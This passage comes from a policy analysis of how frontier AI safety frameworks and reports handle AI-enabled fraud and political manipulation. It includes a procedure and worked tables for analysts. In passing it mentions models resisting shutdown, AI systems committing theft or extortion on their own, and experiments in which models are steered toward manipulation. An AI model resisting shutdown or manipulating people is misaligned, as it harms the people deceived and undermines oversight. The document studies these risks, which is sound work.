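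The 2025 framework closely tracks an ability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. "Net new" means that nobody could have done the same thing, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.

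OpenAI explained dropping persuasion from its framework by referring to its definition of severe harm, which counts deaths, injuries and financial losses. A stolen election might not qualify, even if its effects were permanent. The framework leaves out most political harm, which avoids the problem of valuing it in dollars. Fraud probably wouldn't qualify either, since the losses in FBI complaints that mention AI came to less than $1 billion in 2025. OpenAI says it deals with many lesser harms by other means and set a high threshold so that the worst risks get enough attention.

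OpenAI returned to manipulation in May 2026, when it published a second framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the first three, but for manipulation it estimates neither and has set no risk levels. It argues that monitoring a model after release may deal with manipulation better than testing the model beforehand. That is plausible for influence operations, because a laboratory test can't show whether a campaign will find an audience.

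The second framework has a much lower severity threshold. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, "arising from a single incident". The $100 billion event in the earlier example meets that threshold. A million separate thefts of $1,000 may not, although the expected loss is the same. The framework mentions theft and extortion under loss of control, but only when an AI system commits them on its own.

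OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. The reasons it gave concerned cyberattacks and the control of its own models, not fraud or persuasion. It was still applying the 2025 thresholds in September.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, a few months after OpenAI dropped manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so it could cover a scheme that persuades people to hand over their savings as well as one that changes their votes.

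Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps manipulation as one of three types of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review that dates this version to April 2026, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

In March, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the manipulation threshold "exploratory". The company also described experiments in which researchers measure participants' attitudes, randomly assign them to AI or non-AI conditions, and then measure their attitudes and behaviour again. In some of the AI conditions, the researchers explicitly steered the model towards manipulation. The aim is to measure how well manipulation works and, separately, how often a model attempts it. These experiments begin to provide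 the measurement that OpenAI's framework lacks, though they measure effects on paid participants rather than harm to a country.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI that can automate AI research. It left out persuasion because the company thought this ability was not yet well enough understood. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so its current position may differ.

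The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists the same four risks as OpenAI's second framework and requires companies that sign it to look for others. Its description of harmful manipulation concerns large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, so a scam aimed at one family would not fit it, though one aimed at millions of people might.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the only one of these documents with separate sections on crime and manipulation. Bengio and colleagues write that real-world manipulation with AI is documented but not yet widespread, and that it may increase as models improve. They don't rank the two risks or recommend policies, but they describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected. Waiting is probably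 riskier for political manipulation than for crime, because the effects of manipulation may take much longer to prove.

| Document | Fraud | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | No category | Dropped, after inclusion in 2023 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | No category | Included, without risk levels |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | No category | Included, with an exploratory threshold |
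| Anthropic, October 2024 version | No category | Left out as not well enough understood |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Not among the four named risks | One of the four |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Included under criminal activity | Included |

The companies' frameworks exist mainly to decide whether a model is safe enough to develop or release, and they concentrate on disasters that a company must prevent in advance. Their omission of fraud doesn't mean the companies consider it unimportant. Companies deal with ordinary fraud by banning users and reporting what they find. Anthropic's September 2026 report, for example, covers fraud and influence operations among seven areas of harm. A government dividing its budget has a different task, and it can't take its priorities from a list designed for decisions about releasing models.

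### A procedure for analysts

An analyst who has to compare the two kinds of misuse could proceed as follows:

1. List everyone involved by role and motive, including clients, contractors and suppliers. Record an unknown motive as unknown.
2. Choose one unit, such as victims a year, and estimate frequency in that unit. Don't compare victims of one kind of misuse with posts or campaigns of another.
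3. Estimate severity separately, at first in its natural units, such as dollars, deaths or changed election results. If a conversion into money is necessary, state the price.
4. Estimate uplift as the share of the harm that would not have happened without AI.
5. Give each estimate a range and label it as measured, inferred or guessed.
6. Change the guesses and see whether the ranking survives.

The UK AI Security Institute's fraud evaluation is a useful example of how to keep these estimates separate. The researchers chose three crimes based on how common and harmful they are, then tested separately how much AI would help with them. They also varied the offender, from a lone criminal without technical skills to an organised group. The choice of AI model affected how usable the answers were far more than the type of offender did (a spread of 4.82 compared with 0.35 on the scale of their statistical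 analysis). An analyst with little time should therefore probably find out which models criminals can access before refining the description of the criminals.

The next table applies steps 2 to 5 to two risks in an imaginary country:

| | Investment scams | Deception that changes a national election |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 20,000–60,000 victims a year (inferred from complaints) | 0.1–3% chance a year (guessed) |
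| Severity | $10,000 per victim (measured) | $10–100 billion (guessed) |
| Uplift | 5–40% of the harm (guessed) | 10–90% of the harm (guessed) |
| Expected yearly harm from AI | $10–240 million | $1 million–$2.7 billion |

The range of estimates for elections contains the whole range for scams, so the analyst can't rank the two. Even an exact figure for scams would not make a ranking possible, but better evidence on elections might, so research on elections is more valuable to a government choosing between them. A bank deciding how to protect its customers can ignore the election estimates.
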